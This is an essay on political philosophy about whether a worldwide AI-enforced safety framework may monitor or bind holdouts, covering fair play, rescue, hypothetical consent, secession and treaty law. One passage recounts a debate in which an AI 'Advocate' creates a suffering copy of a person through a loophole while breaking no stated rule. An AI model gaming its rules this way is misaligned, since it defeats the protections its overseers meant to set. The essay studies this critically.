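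An AI might even write the laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant would count a monarch's government as republican if the monarch made laws in the name of the people's will and left others to enforce them. An AI could perhaps do this more impartially than a king. But Kant also made the sovereign the judge of whether its laws met this standard. Subjects could criticise a bad law in print, but they had no right to rebel. An AI sovereign could therefore judge in good faith that it spoke for the solitary individual, and he would have no authority to overrule it.

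Kant feared a universal monarchy because he thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so that a single world ruler would become a soulless despot and the state would finally collapse into anarchy. An Enforcer might prevent the collapse, because its reach need not weaken with distance. That would make a well-designed framework more secure, but it would also make a despotic one much harder to end. Kant held that revolution is wrong, but that people must obey the new government once one has succeeded. No revolution could succeed against an Enforcer that nobody can overpower, so institutions able to restrain it would have to be in place before the Enforcer takes power.

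## Fair play, rescue and hypothetical consent as grounds for binding refusers

Kant's argument for compelling people to enter a civil condition has no clear implication for the community of 5,000. Modern philosophers have proposed other grounds for binding people who never agreed, and four of these grounds bear on holdouts: the holdout benefits from other people's restraint, coercing him is necessary to save others, everyone has a duty to support just institutions, and he would have agreed under better conditions.

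The community is a good test because it would keep the rules and pay the contribution, and objects only to the monitoring. Full membership would also subject it to any amendment the other members passed, so an argument for forced inclusion has to justify the monitoring and the exposure to future amendments as well as the rules and the contribution.

### Fair play

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed the principle of fair play in 1955, and John Rawls, the author of *A Theory of Justice*, later adopted it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007), Hart held that people who restrict their liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise have "a right to a similar submission from those who have benefited". Applied to the community, the argument has four premises:

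1. The members run a just and mutually beneficial scheme, and they restrict their own liberty to keep it going.
2. The community benefits from their restraint, since an engineered plague would reach its valley too.
3. Anyone who benefits from such restraint owes the members similar restraint in return.
4. The members may use force to collect what people owe them.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick attacks the third premise with a story about a neighbourhood. Some residents find a public address system and draw up a rota that assigns each adult one day to play records, read the news and tell funny stories. You never agreed to take part, but you have sometimes opened your window to listen. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thinks you plainly don't have to take it, even though you enjoyed the broadcasts and the others gave up their days to provide them, because you might prefer having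 no broadcasts to giving up a day. Similarly, nobody may throw a book into your house and then take your money to pay for it.

Nozick still objects if we require the benefit to be worth more to you than your share of the work. You might barely gain while your neighbours gain a great deal, and it isn't obvious that you owe as much work as they do. Or you might want them to broadcast readings from the Talmud instead, and taking your turn would make their programme harder to change. Similarly, if the community wanted a framework that relied on human inspectors, it could object that taking part in the existing one would make it harder to change.

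Nozick also rejects Hart's premise that if you owe someone an action, he may force you to do it. Nozick imagines a cautious person who promises to do something only after the other party has promised not to force him. The cautious person then owes the action, but it is implausible that the other party may force him to perform it. The community might therefore have a duty of fairness that the Enforcer has no right to enforce.

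Defenders of fair play mostly agree that you can ignore the rota, but they disagree about why. Simmons separates accepting a benefit from merely receiving it, and thinks that receiving it alone creates no obligation. This is a serious problem for any government, because defence and public order reach everyone, including people who would refuse them if they could. Simmons allows that a person can accept such a benefit by knowing that it comes from other people's cooperation and thinking it worth what they ask in return. The community, however, thinks protection is worth the money but not the monitoring, so on Simmons's test it hasn't accepted protection on the members' terms.

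The philosopher George Klosko replies that acceptance doesn't matter if the benefit is important enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* recounts his example of a man whose neighbours have set up a scheme of mutual protection around him. The man stays out because he finds taking part burdensome and time-consuming, and Klosko thinks he wrongs his neighbours by enjoying safety that depends on their sacrifices. Klosko sets three conditions for such an obligation. The goods must be worth the effort of providing them, practically everyone must need them for a satisfactory life, and the scheme must distribute benefits and burdens fairly.

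Protection against an engineered plague seems to qualify. Suppose again that the framework cuts the chance of a global catastrophe this century from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, and that the catastrophe would kill half the community. The framework then prevents 225 deaths in the community on average. If each person contributes $20 a year, the community pays $10 million over the century, or about $44,000 for each death avoided, which is good value. The community has already offered to pay.

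The members might answer that money isn't enough. They put up with being watched, so a "similar submission" would mean that the community does too. This is the best fair-play argument for monitoring, but it fits badly with Klosko's condition about burdens. A sensor that is a small nuisance to most members would make the 5,000 break their faith every day. The members' restraint also matters because it produces safety. If the community could show by other means that it had no dangerous laboratory, it would give the members the same safety they give it. If it couldn't, the members' real complaint would be that it might endanger them, not that it was free riding.

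An AI Enforcer makes fair play harder to apply in another way. Simmons doubts that modern states are cooperative enterprises, since people tend to regard public benefits as something they buy from a central authority with their taxes. That view would be even more natural if machines did nearly all the work. Nozick argues that nobody may demand payment for benefits that cost nothing to provide, and an Enforcer that already guards 8 billion people might be able to guard 5,000 more at almost no extra cost.

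Simmons also suspects that Klosko's argument is no longer about fair play. If the holdout's obligation comes from how badly people need protection, rather than from the holdout's enjoyment of it, then it is a duty to help supply essential goods to others.

### Rescue

Wellman and Simmons (2005), in *Is There a Duty to Obey the Law?*, take opposite sides on whether citizens must obey their state. Christopher Heath Wellman bases his case on duties to rescue others. His premise is that people may coerce someone when this is necessary to save others from serious danger and the burden on the person coerced is reasonable. He then claims that everyone would be in serious danger without a state, that only a body able to coerce everyone in a territory can remove the danger, and that it can do so without placing an unreasonable burden on any of them. If so, the state may coerce even people who never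 agreed to it, because refusing a benefit for oneself doesn't waive other people's safety.

*Samaritanism and Political Obligation* (Klosko 2003) discusses two examples from an earlier article by Wellman. In one, a woman has a heart attack, and her friend takes a stranger's unlocked car to get her to hospital, then returns it with a note of apology. In the other, several people can escape from danger only by bus, and three of them each own one part of it. Wellman thinks a mechanic may take the parts and assemble the bus, whether or not the owners agree, and that a state's coercion is justified in much the same way.

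This argument easily justifies stopping dangerous acts. If the community's chemistry workshop began to culture a lethal virus, the members could shut it down even if no one in the valley had signed the framework or meant harm. Monitoring is harder to justify, because the friend may take the car only if she has no other way to reach the hospital, such as a waiting taxi. Likewise, if the members can rule out a laboratory without watching people, the rescue argument does not justify watching them.

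Even if they can't, they would still have to show that the burden on the community was reasonable. Klosko points out that duties of rescue are usually limited. You must save a drowning child even if it ruins your expensive shoes, but you needn't run into a burning building that might collapse. He concludes that a duty of rescue can't justify heavy taxes, let alone military service.

The example framework largely avoids that difficulty, because a $20 contribution is more like the shoes and members have no wars to fight. But for people who believe that God forbids them to live under observation, the monitoring may be more like the burning building. Wellman tried to reduce such costs by subtracting what the coerced person gains, since whoever gives up a bus part also gets a seat on the bus. Klosko objects that this relies on benefits to the coerced person, which Wellman had rejected as paternalistic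 in the fair-play argument. Such benefits are also worth little to someone whose faith forbids her to accept them.

The community's own view of the burden can't always be decisive, though, because then a sect that considered a lethal virus sacred could keep it. If one hidden laboratory could kill millions, and only monitoring could find it, the members would have a strong case for watching the valley. But that case would rest entirely on the danger, so it would disappear once they had a less intrusive way to check.

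Rescue less clearly supports the yearly contribution. At $20 a person, the community's share would be $100,000 out of $160 billion, and nobody would be in danger if it never arrived. Wellman faces a similar problem with ordinary laws, since most states would survive any one person's disobedience. In *Doing One's Fair Share*, a chapter of the same book, he concedes that showing a state may coerce people doesn't show that they have a duty to obey it. To establish that duty, he appeals to fairness and treats obedience as each person's share of a common task of rescue.

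This version of fairness is more convincing than Hart's. Suppose ten people on a beach can pull in a drowning swimmer with a rope, and eight would be enough. If two walk away, they don't endanger the swimmer, but they leave the others to do work that all ten should have shared. They can't reply, as the man with the rota could, that they never wanted the benefit. Likewise, the community has a duty to help prevent plagues, whether or not it wants protection for itself.

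Rescue supports very little else that membership involves. Wellman and Simmons discuss the objection that it can't justify laws that demand extreme sacrifices or save nobody from danger, and Wellman uses conscription and compulsory voting as test cases. The example framework lets its members vote without requiring them to, but it binds them to the result. If the valley community ignored an amendment about the length of the Enforcer's annual report, nobody would be less safe. Rescue could justify imposing each amendment on the community only if that amendment itself protected someone from danger.

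The political theorist Laura Valentini defends a broader view she calls Social Samaritanism. She argues that within a political community people may always enforce the duty to help those in need, whether the help is money or physical effort. That could justify demanding a good deal from the framework's members. But it assumes that the people concerned already belong to the same political community, which the 5,000 deny.

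### The duty to support just institutions

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls argued that most citizens have no general obligation to obey the law, because they have done nothing to take one on. He thought that everyone instead has a natural duty, whatever they have done, to support and comply with just institutions that "exist and apply to us". If the framework is just, and exists and applies to the community, the community must support it. Unlike the argument from rescue, this one would cover all of membership, including the amendments.

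The philosopher Jeremy Waldron explains why the duty might cover laws that people think are mistaken. People disagree in good faith about what justice requires, but still need to settle on one course of action. A majority vote gives neither side's opinion extra weight, so the losers can see that the procedure treated them as equals. In a worldwide vote, the community would have one vote in every 1.6 million. It would lose whenever its faith set it apart from everyone else, but Waldron could fairly say that any group of 5,000 would be in the same position.

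Simmons objects to this duty much as he objected to Kant's. A duty to support just institutions doesn't by itself settle which ones a person must support, a difficulty known as the particularity problem. Suppose a rival framework had the same four rules and an equally good safety record, but used human inspectors. The community might gladly join it. The members could reply that their own framework is the one that applies to the valley, but this may mean only that they claim authority there, and the rival's members could make the same claim.

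The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies, including Waldron's. Like Kant, he relies on proximity, since people who live close together especially need common rules. This reasoning extends to the whole world only on matters where people everywhere can seriously affect one another, such as pathogens and superintelligence. On most other matters, the community has too few dealings with distant members to need common rules with them.

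The political theorist Anna Stilz also replies, arguing that justice is a way of treating people, not a result that anyone may bring about by whatever means he thinks best. A citizen of a liberal democracy can treat her fellow citizens justly only by following the law they share, so she can't choose to support a better government abroad instead. Simmons objects that, on this view, if one liberal democracy conquered another and gave its people full citizenship, they would at once owe obedience to the conqueror, which he finds absurd. His case is uncomfortably close to forced inclusion, in which the members would install sensors in the valley and give its residents the vote, and having the vote would then oblige the residents to accept the sensors.

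The members might say that no rival exists, so their framework is the only one available to support. This is a good answer if nobody wanted to build another, but a poor one if the members used the third rule to keep rivals out. They could still argue for a common list of forbidden pathogens, since two enforcers with different lists could each leave gaps. But a common list, like a common threshold for superintelligence, doesn't require common membership.

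Many defenders of the natural duty also limit it. Some say that a legal order loses its authority if it denies people certain basic rights, such as freedom of conscience. They are vague about how severe the denial has to be, but a framework that put sensors in every home in the valley without first trying anything gentler would be close to the limit on any reasonable view. Klosko adds that Rawls limits most natural duties by how much they burden the person who has them, but not the duty to comply with existing just institutions, and that this difference would need explaining. If the same limit applied to that duty, the community could again object that monitoring burdens it too much.

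### What the community would have agreed to

Hypothetical consent seems to avoid the particularity problem because it concerns this framework and this community. Its two premises are that a rule binds anyone who would accept it if well informed and fair-minded, and that the community would accept the framework if it knew the true odds of a plague.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Suppose the community would have sold its lower field for $50,000 last spring, but nobody asked. A farmer who leaves $50,000 on the gatepost in autumn and starts ploughing can't defend himself by saying that the community would have agreed. A promise binds because someone made it, and the community made none. His defence is weaker still if he did ask in spring and the community refused, as it has refused the framework.

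The usual reply is that hypothetical consent tests whether a law is reasonable, by asking whether everyone could accept it, and was never meant to stand for a promise. Kant used the original contract as an idea for judging whether a state is legitimate, not as a record of people agreeing to be governed. The reply is right, but anyone who accepts it can no longer claim that the holdout has bound himself.

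As a test of reasonableness, hypothetical consent depends heavily on what the imagined people are like. The rules against attack and mass-casualty weapons do well on almost any version, since the real community already accepts them. Monitoring does well if the imagined people have no religious objection to it, but then they are not much like the people in the valley. If they keep their faith and learn the true odds, some may decide that God would permit a sensor, and others will still refuse. The members can't find out which by reasoning among themselves, so they would have to ask the people in the valley.

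The political philosopher David Estlund argues that refusing consent is void when it is wrong to refuse, just as consent to slavery is void because it is wrong to give it. If the community ought to accept monitoring, its refusal would therefore not prevent it from being bound. Gopal Sreenivasan has questioned whether consent adds anything to this argument, since whatever makes the refusal wrong may be enough to create the duty directly. The community's refusal would presumably be wrong because it left other people in serious danger when the burden of accepting monitoring was reasonable. That is Wellman's argument again, and the framework's members would still have to prove the danger and show that the burden was reasonable.

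Varden explains why Simmons thinks even a state that enforces only people's existing rights needs their actual consent. If the state may do only what individuals could do for themselves, individuals must be free to do it without the state. Anyone who thinks the Enforcer merely protects rights people already have would need to explain why the community can't protect its own rights.

### Stopping, charging and enrolling

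Rescue is the members' best ground for stopping dangerous acts. It requires no agreement from the community, and it covers accidents as well as attacks. The test of reasonable agreement supports the same restrictions, and the natural duty of justice adds a reason to settle doubtful cases by a common standard. Monitoring is justified only as far as the danger makes it necessary, and only if the burden on the community is reasonable.

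Fair play can justify asking for a share of the cost, provided the protection is as important as Klosko requires. The case is stronger when paying that share is part of a duty to rescue that the community would have anyway. Taking the money by force needs a further argument, because Nozick is right that not every debt is enforceable. The members needn't settle whether force would be justified here, since this community has offered to pay.

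Only the natural duty of justice comes close to justifying full membership, and it doesn't explain why the community owes support to this framework rather than to one it could join in good conscience. Klosko has suggested combining principles, with reciprocity supporting some of a state's functions and rescue supporting others. Simmons replies that several unsatisfactory principles are unlikely to make a satisfactory theory. Combining principles does help in the case of holdouts when each principle supports a different demand. The members could close a virus laboratory in the valley and bill the community for its share of preventing plagues, but neither demand would give them authority to bind the community to next year's amendments.

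## Secession and the right to leave when no place lies outside

If the valley of the 5,000 lies inside a state that signed the example framework, the state may have enrolled them all by signing, whatever they think about living under observation. They would then have to justify leaving the framework, which is harder than justifying never having joined.

### Never joining, emigrating and seceding

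If no signatory state governs the solitary individual's land, he has nothing to leave, and the members must show what authority they have over him. A woman who moves from the valley to a city emigrates, and her old neighbours stay under the same rules. A group secedes when it stays where it is and takes its land out of a state's authority. *Secession, Group Rights and the Grounds of Political Obligation* quotes the philosopher Allen Buchanan on the difference, which is that emigrants dispute only a state's power to keep people in, while secessionists dispute its authority over the place where they live.

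Nobody could emigrate from a worldwide framework, because every destination would be inside it. The fourth rule lets people leave a community, but any community they join has the same Enforcer. People who want to leave the framework itself must therefore secede, which means justifying a claim to land as well as their wish to leave. Seceding from their state would not be enough, since a new state of 5,000 people that inherited the old state's signature to the framework would also inherit its sensors.

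The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession* distinguishes permission to secede from a claim-right to secede. A group has permission if it does nothing wrong by seceding, but others may still be free to stop it. If it has a claim-right, others must not interfere. Permission can be useful against an ordinary government, because secessionists sometimes win, but it is useless against an Enforcer that nobody can resist unless the framework's members also have a duty to let the group go.

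### Secession as a remedy for injustice

Buchanan treats secession much like revolution, as a last resort against serious and persistent injustice. He lists three injustices that can justify it without the state's agreement: large-scale violations of basic human rights, unjust annexation, and persistent violation of an agreement to let a group govern itself. More recently he has considered adding a fourth, a state's refusal to negotiate about self-government with a group that has a reasonable claim to it. In his theory, a state's claim to territory rests on providing justice there, so a state that persistently fails to do so can lose its claim.

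Under this theory, the community's best case would rest on a broken promise. Suppose the members agreed to send human inspectors once a year, then installed sensors and ignored every complaint. That would resemble Slobodan Milošević's destruction of Kosovo's autonomy in 1989, which the Stanford entry gives as an example. A claim of annexation would be weaker. The Baltic republics could say in 1991 that they were taking back what the Soviet Union had seized from them, but they had been recognised states, and the valley probably never was. Constant observation may violate the community's freedom of conscience, but that is far less serious than genocide, and the members would say that the observation prevents plagues.

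The framework has few rules, which makes injustice harder to identify. Under those rules, the Enforcer wrongs the community only if it attacks people or traps them in the valley, and putting a sensor in a kitchen does neither. If nothing else counted as injustice, people would have fewer grounds for complaint under a framework with fewer rules. A remedial right to secede therefore needs a list of wrongs from outside the framework, such as a declaration of human rights, and a judge other than the Enforcer.

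The community can also reply with Buchanan's account of territory, on which authority over land comes from providing justice there. A framework that protects against plagues but provides no land registry or civil courts would then have a much narrower claim to the valley than a state does.

*Secession as a remedial right* (2007) agrees with Buchanan that nations may secede unilaterally only as a remedy for injustice, but argues that they have a general right to self-determination. On that view, refusing a nation any self-government could itself be an injustice. The 5,000 would first have to show that they are a nation, rather than only a congregation that has land.

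The 5,000 are better described as a permanent minority, a group whose basic values will always lose under the existing institutions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has yet developed a full theory of secession for such groups. The closest is Anna Stilz's view that a persistently alienated minority deserves some institutional response if its demands are compatible with basic justice and institutions can feasibly meet them. A minority that wanted to keep slaves, for example, would have no claim. Stilz thinks the response will usually be more self-government within the state, because independence threatens stability and may lead to violence. The community might therefore get its own inspectors and an exemption from amendments unrelated to safety.

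### Secession by choice

Other philosophers think a group may secede without having suffered any injustice. Harry Beran bases this right on consent. If a government's authority depends on the agreement of the people it governs, a region that no longer agrees may leave.

Wellman, who also defended the argument from rescue, thinks consent alone would permit too much. In *A Theory of Secession*, he calls an unqualified defence of freedom of association "a recipe for anarchism", because a state needs continuous territory to function. He would let a group secede if a majority in its territory votes to, the group is willing and able to run a functioning state, and the remaining state can still function without it. He argues that a state has a claim to land only because it needs the land to protect people's rights, so the claim lapses once a region can protect those rights itself and the rest of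 the country can manage without it. Beran and David Gauthier add conditions of fairness, which *Secession and Political Capacity* describes as more demanding than Wellman's test of whether both sides can function.

The community would easily win a vote in its own valley, but it is less clear whether it could run a state. *Liberalism, Self-Determination, and Secession* grants the right to secede only to groups large enough to perform a state's functions. But Tuvalu, with only about 10,000 people, is a member of the United Nations, and AI could do much of the work of the doctors, judges and accountants that a small country lacks.

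However, the community wants to leave the framework, so the functions that matter most are the framework's. The valley might not be able to stop one of its own chemists from culturing a virus in a barn, since its people may be as unwilling to watch one another as they are to let the Enforcer watch them. Such a failure could endanger everyone else, and the risk grows with the number of groups that leave. Suppose an unmonitored group of 5,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of releasing a catastrophic pathogen. If one such group leaves, it adds a risk of about 1 in 1,000 over a century, which the members might accept. If all 8 billion people left in groups of 5,000, there would be 1.6 million groups and about 16 releases a year.

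The members may therefore have more reason to fear the precedent than to fear the valley itself. The Stanford entry makes a similar objection to Wellman. Allowing one secession may help establish a more permissive international rule, and groups that don't meet his conditions may then use it too.

Wellman's conditions cover whether the new state and the old one can each provide basic justice, but not whether the split will start a war that kills people elsewhere. The Stanford entry contrasts Norway's peaceful separation from Sweden in 1905 with Croatia's from Yugoslavia in the early 1990s, which set off a genocidal conflict. It would have been unreasonable to make the Norwegians prove that Sweden had oppressed them, but a majority vote was plainly not enough to justify secession in Yugoslavia. The entry concludes that choice theories are more plausible where secession is safe, and remedial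 theories where it is dangerous.

On this view, the community's right to leave depends a good deal on sensor technology. If instruments at the edge of the valley can rule out a pathogen laboratory, the community is more like Norway, and its wish to govern itself may be enough. If nobody can tell from outside what is in the barns, it would need a serious grievance, and even then it might get only self-government within the framework. The most sensible arrangement might be partial secession, in which the community gives up its vote and is free of the yearly contribution and future amendments, but still has to show that it has no laboratory.

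Would-be members could also appeal to choice theories. If the 8 million people who want to join lived together in one region of the state of 20 million, Wellman might accept their right to secede and bring that region into the framework. If they were scattered among the other 12 million, they would have no territory to take and would have to emigrate. The danger of violence would also count against the region's secession, especially if the state's government had powerful AI.

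### Where does it stop?

Suppose the community votes to leave by 4,000 to 1,000, and 600 of those who voted against live together in the lower village. By the community's own argument, the village may vote to stay in the framework. A hamlet in the village may then vote to leave with the rest of the community, and a farmhouse in the hamlet may vote to stay in the framework. Opponents of Catalan independence made this point by inventing Tabarnia, a coastal region that would leave an independent Catalonia to stay in Spain. Kühn, in *Democracy, Free Association and Boundary Delimitation*, uses Tabarnia to show that liberal arguments from consent are awkward for nationalists, who don't usually think their own nation can be divided.

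Beran accepts much of this, and would require a seceding majority to let minorities inside its territory secede in turn where that is practicable. Wellman relies on viability to stop repeated secession, since smaller groups are less likely to be able to run a state. That works fairly well today but would work less well after transformative AI, because a hamlet whose machines handled its medicine, accounts and defence might be viable, and eventually a single household might be too.

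Wellman's other reason, that states need continuous territory, would also weaken. Human police can't easily enforce different laws in next-door houses, but an Enforcer could keep track of which households had joined. Neighbours would still need a common court for disputes about things like fences, but a local court would be enough.

One could also accept that even a single person has the right to leave. A man who leaves the framework to live alone with an axe gives up his vote and the framework's benefits, still may not attack anybody, and threatens no one. The idea sounds absurd because we imagine a country dissolving into millions of tiny kingdoms, each with its own army. The objection to letting the man leave is much stronger if he has a gene-synthesis machine, but the danger then comes from the machine, and it would be just as great if he left with 5,000 neighbours.

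Procedural requirements can also slow secession. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein opposes writing a right to secede into a constitution, because minorities would threaten to leave whenever they lost a vote. Buchanan replies that a constitution can make leaving difficult without making it impossible. Ethiopia's constitution, for example, requires two large majorities and a waiting period. A five-year wait would help separate sincere holdouts from strategic ones, since people whose faith forbids observation will probably still want to leave afterward. But if one of the majorities had to come from the world's voters, a community seeking to leave would probably never get it.

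Buchanan also thinks a right to leave can help a union's founders. When nobody knows how a new union will work, some groups may join only if they can leave later. States like treaties they can withdraw from for the same reason. A framework with a workable exit might therefore have fewer holdouts at the start.

None of these replies helps the 400 opponents who live outside the lower village and so can't secede with it. The Stanford entry raises the question of whether people in their position should keep citizenship of the old state, or receive compensation if a change in property law costs them money. Under the framework, they might instead want to keep the Enforcer's protection in a valley that has just voted to remove its sensors.

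### The duty to negotiate

In *Judgment in Reference* (1998), the Supreme Court of Canada held that Quebec could not secede on its own authority under either the Canadian constitution or international law. International law gives a people a right to secede if it is part of a colonial empire or under foreign domination, and possibly if its state denies it any meaningful self-government. The judges thought Quebec met none of these conditions.

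The Supreme Court of Canada also held that if a clear majority of Quebecers, asked a clear question, voted to leave, the federal government and the other provinces could not ignore the result and would have to negotiate. Quebec could not dictate the terms. The talks would be between two legitimate majorities, Quebec's and Canada's, and would have to respect the rights of minorities inside and outside Quebec. The law did not settle the outcome of the talks in advance.

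This is an attractive model for the framework. The members would not have to release every group that asked, but they could no longer dismiss a clear vote in the valley. They would have to explain which dangers the monitoring addressed and consider the community's proposals for other ways to address them, such as sensors at the valley's edge. The community would have to consider the members' safety and the thousand people who voted to stay.

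But the duty is hard to enforce. The Supreme Court of Canada left politicians to decide what counts as a clear majority and a clear question, and said courts would not supervise the political side of the talks. A federal draft bill published by the Privy Council Office then gave the House of Commons an important role in judging whether the question and the majority were clear enough, so one side would help decide whether it had to negotiate.

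If talks failed, Quebec could still declare independence unlawfully and hope that foreign governments would recognise it. The judges accepted that this might work, and added that other countries would probably consider how both sides had behaved, which gives each side a reason to negotiate honestly. A worldwide framework would remove that reason, because there would be no foreign governments to judge either side's conduct, and the Enforcer could leave the sensors where they were. To make the duty to negotiate enforceable, the members would need a tribunal they did not control, with power to rule that a vote was clear, that talks had been a sham, and that the sensors must come down in the meantime.

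### Leaving every community but not the framework

Nozick's framework for utopia and Scott Alexander's Archipelago give people so many places to go that asking for their consent might seem unnecessary. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick imagines that everyone can create a world by picturing it, and that its inhabitants can leave for worlds they create themselves. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can think of another stable world they would rather live in. Since people want different things, there will be many stable worlds, each the best possible for those who live there. Nozick's real-world version replaces worlds with communities that people can found, join and leave, under a minimal state that stops the communities from attacking one another.

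Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, calls the minimal state a meta-association, an association in which other associations operate. He points out that people may choose their association but not their meta-association, so even those who want a different meta-association have to live under the minimal state. Bader thinks any meta-association would have this fault, because people's wishes about how everybody should live conflict, and no arrangement can satisfy them all. The minimal state can at least satisfy whatever wishes people have about their own communities.

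The example framework can't do even that. The 5,000 want a community that nobody observes, and they are not trying to decide how other people live. Under continuous monitoring, no such community can exist anywhere. Bader argues that any restriction on what communities can be like will leave some people without the one they think best, so by his standard a framework with monitoring is more than minimal. The restriction may be worth accepting to prevent a plague, but the members could not then tell the community that it was free to live as it liked.

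The right to leave also protects people less than it seems to. Bader notes that someone may stay in a community she dislikes because moving costs too much, so her staying does not show that she is content. Nozick would also let a community hold people to a contract to remain, although his argument about utopia seems to require that they can leave as soon as they change their minds. Rule four has the same ambiguity. If a man commits to a monastery for ten years and wants to leave after two, the Enforcer has to decide whether "anyone may leave" includes him.

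Alexander tells a more detailed story in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). A wizard reveals a chain of unsettled islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians, social-justice activists and dieters who can't resist free doughnuts all set up communities with their own rules. A united government, UniGov, collects taxes, bans war between the communities, stops pollution that crosses borders, and prevents any community from broadcasting to another that doesn't want to listen.

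UniGov's most important job is to make sure people can leave their communities. A daughter who no longer fits in can go to the nearest UniGov embassy and get a free ticket to another island. If her community tries to stop her, UniGov destroys the city. Children may not know they can leave, so every child takes a class from a UniGov teacher about the other communities and how to reach them.

Every destination UniGov offers is under UniGov. The daughter can go to another island, to the capital, which accepts everyone, or to a new colony if she finds enough companions. Alexander mentions a barbaric world outside the Archipelago, but UniGov issues no tickets to it. Rousseau's limit on the residence rule therefore applies here too. Staying on an island may show that people accept its rules, but not that they accept UniGov. Even if the 5,000 had an island to themselves, UniGov would still tax them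 and send them a teacher.

Alexander himself doubts that many people would use a right to leave. Americans can move between fifty states with different laws, or try Canada, but very few do so for political reasons, because they have jobs, friends and families where they are. He also concedes that the real world lacks the empty islands in his story. AI might partly make up for this by making it cheap to build homes at sea or in space, but those homes would still be within the Enforcer's reach.

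### Could anyone leave the Sysop?

In March 2001, Jim Fehlinger asked Yudkowsky on a mailing list about the Sysop, the superintelligence that would enforce basic rules throughout the Solar System. Fehlinger wrote that forever is a long time and the Sysop might go wrong. He asked whether one person could split off a private universe and leave the Sysop and everyone else behind for good, whether two friends could go together, and whether all the Sysop's clients could agree unanimously to get rid of it.

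Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, did not answer these questions directly. He replied that a "Friendly" superintelligence, one that wants what is good for people, would itself conclude that acting as a Sysop was the best way to help them, without anyone programming it to be one. If a catastrophe he considered wildly implausible showed that the arrangement was failing, it would give up the role, and people could then leave "Sysop-free". Torture and child abuse might return, but by then the alternative would be extinction.

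In Yudkowsky's answer, people can leave when the AI decides they should be able to. If the AI still thought the arrangement best, they would have no way to leave, even if all of them wanted to. The example framework is better in this respect because its members can vote to amend it and could presumably vote to end it. But a lone member who wants to leave is no better off than Fehlinger's lone client.

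A Sysop would have reason to refuse someone who wants to leave for a private universe, since that universe could become one of the torture worlds the Sysop was meant to prevent. The objection is weaker if the person takes no means of creating minds or weapons, though somebody would have to check this.

That August the researcher Anders Sandberg gave a reason unrelated to consent for letting people leave. He argued that a Sysop might meet a threat it could not handle, and that everyone might then die because it had never let them spread out. Brian Atkins, who worked with Yudkowsky, replied in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots* (2001), comparing the Sysop to the American constitution, which prevents certain things without limiting what people build on top of it. He also said the Sysop would warn everyone, and would abandon its role if it found a better way. But a warning is only useful to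 people who have somewhere to go. If a framework's designers think their Enforcer has even a small chance of failing badly, some settlements beyond its reach would help insure everyone against that failure. The designers would have to weigh this benefit against the chance that a settlement attacks.

### Rules alone may not protect a person

The pseudonymous writer Roko (2024), in *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, proposes an extreme form of separation. Each person gets their own utopia, arranged by an AI "Advocate" that represents their wishes. Baseline rules forbid unwanted torture and using one utopia as a weapon against another. A holdout who only wants to be left alone might find this very appealing.

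In the comments, Thomas Cederborg objected that the rules would not protect a man he calls Steve, even if they were perfectly enforced. Another man, Bob, wishes nobody harm but thinks an ethical AI must punish heretics, and he considers Steve a heretic. Bob's Advocate may not touch Steve, torture anyone, or create a mind that does not enthusiastically agree to exist. So it designs OldSteve, a version of Steve who believes he has a duty to exist and who suffers terribly because of how his mind works. Steve would be horrified, because he regards OldSteve as himself, but the Advocate has broken no rule.

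Cederborg expects that people could close this gap, but that a superhuman AI would find another that no human had thought of. In his view, Steve's underlying problem arises earlier, when powerful AIs adopt aims about him and he has no say in them. He would give each person influence over the aims an AI adopts about them.

Roko answered that whatever enforces the rules could be as capable as the Advocates, and that AIs could help negotiate better rules. Roko also suggested that a "cosmic block" could keep Bob's Advocate from knowing that Steve exists, and that anyone could stop a computation they objected to by giving up as many resources as it used, after which both sides' resources would be destroyed. Cederborg replied that ten people who needed very little could use the last rule to wipe out nine people they disliked. With equal shares, each of the ten would give up nine tenths of what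 they had and still live comfortably.

The cosmic block is the best of these answers, though Bob could still want to punish heretics in general, and his Advocate could invent some. A more capable enforcer would help only if it could stop things the rules don't mention. It might, for example, forbid OldSteve because he defeats the purpose of the rule against torture. But an enforcer with that much discretion would also be making law.

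The solitary individual is in much the same position as Steve. Under the example framework nobody may attack him, but a neighbour's AI may still buy the land around his, divert his stream, or persuade all his potential trading partners that he is dangerous. Leaving the framework would not help, because the AI would still have the same aims. Cederborg's remedy might help, and he would not have to join anything to benefit from it. Members would have to stop their AIs from adopting hostile aims towards him, and ask him before the AIs adopted any other aims concerning him. It is hard to say how much of a veto this should give him, since an AI trying to prevent plagues needs at least one aim concerning anyone who might be growing a dangerous pathogen.

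## What treaties can require of states that have not joined

Of the three holdouts in the example, only the state of 20 million can appeal to an established body of law about refusal. States have always declined to join some treaties, and international lawyers have settled much of what the signatories may demand of states that do. By default, signatories may demand nothing of a non-party, meaning a state that has not consented to be bound by the treaty.

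A treaty cannot by itself impose obligations on a state that has not joined it. This rule appears in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which governs how states make, change and end treaties. The Convention grew out of the *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The Commission called the rule "one of the bulwarks of the independence and equality of States". Its members disagreed about whether a treaty can give rights to a non-party, but they all agreed on the rule about obligations.

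### Articles 34 to 38

Article 34 states the general rule that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state (the Convention's name for a non-party) without its consent. Mexico once argued that an 1885 treaty required France to notify other states when it claimed Clipperton Island. The argument failed partly because Mexico had not signed the treaty.

Article 35 allows a non-party to take on an obligation if the treaty's parties intend this and the non-party expressly accepts in writing. In effect, the two sides make a second, smaller agreement. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles described some old customs-free zones on the French side of the Swiss border as out of date. Switzerland, which was not a party, told France that it accepted the relevant article on certain conditions but did not agree to abolish the zones. France later claimed that the article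 had abolished them, but the Permanent Court of International Justice held that it bound Switzerland only as far as Switzerland had accepted it. The state of 20 million could likewise accept the framework's ban on mass-casualty weapons and refuse supervision of its AI. Living alongside the members wouldn't count as acceptance under Article 35, although Locke treated even using a country's roads as consent to its government.

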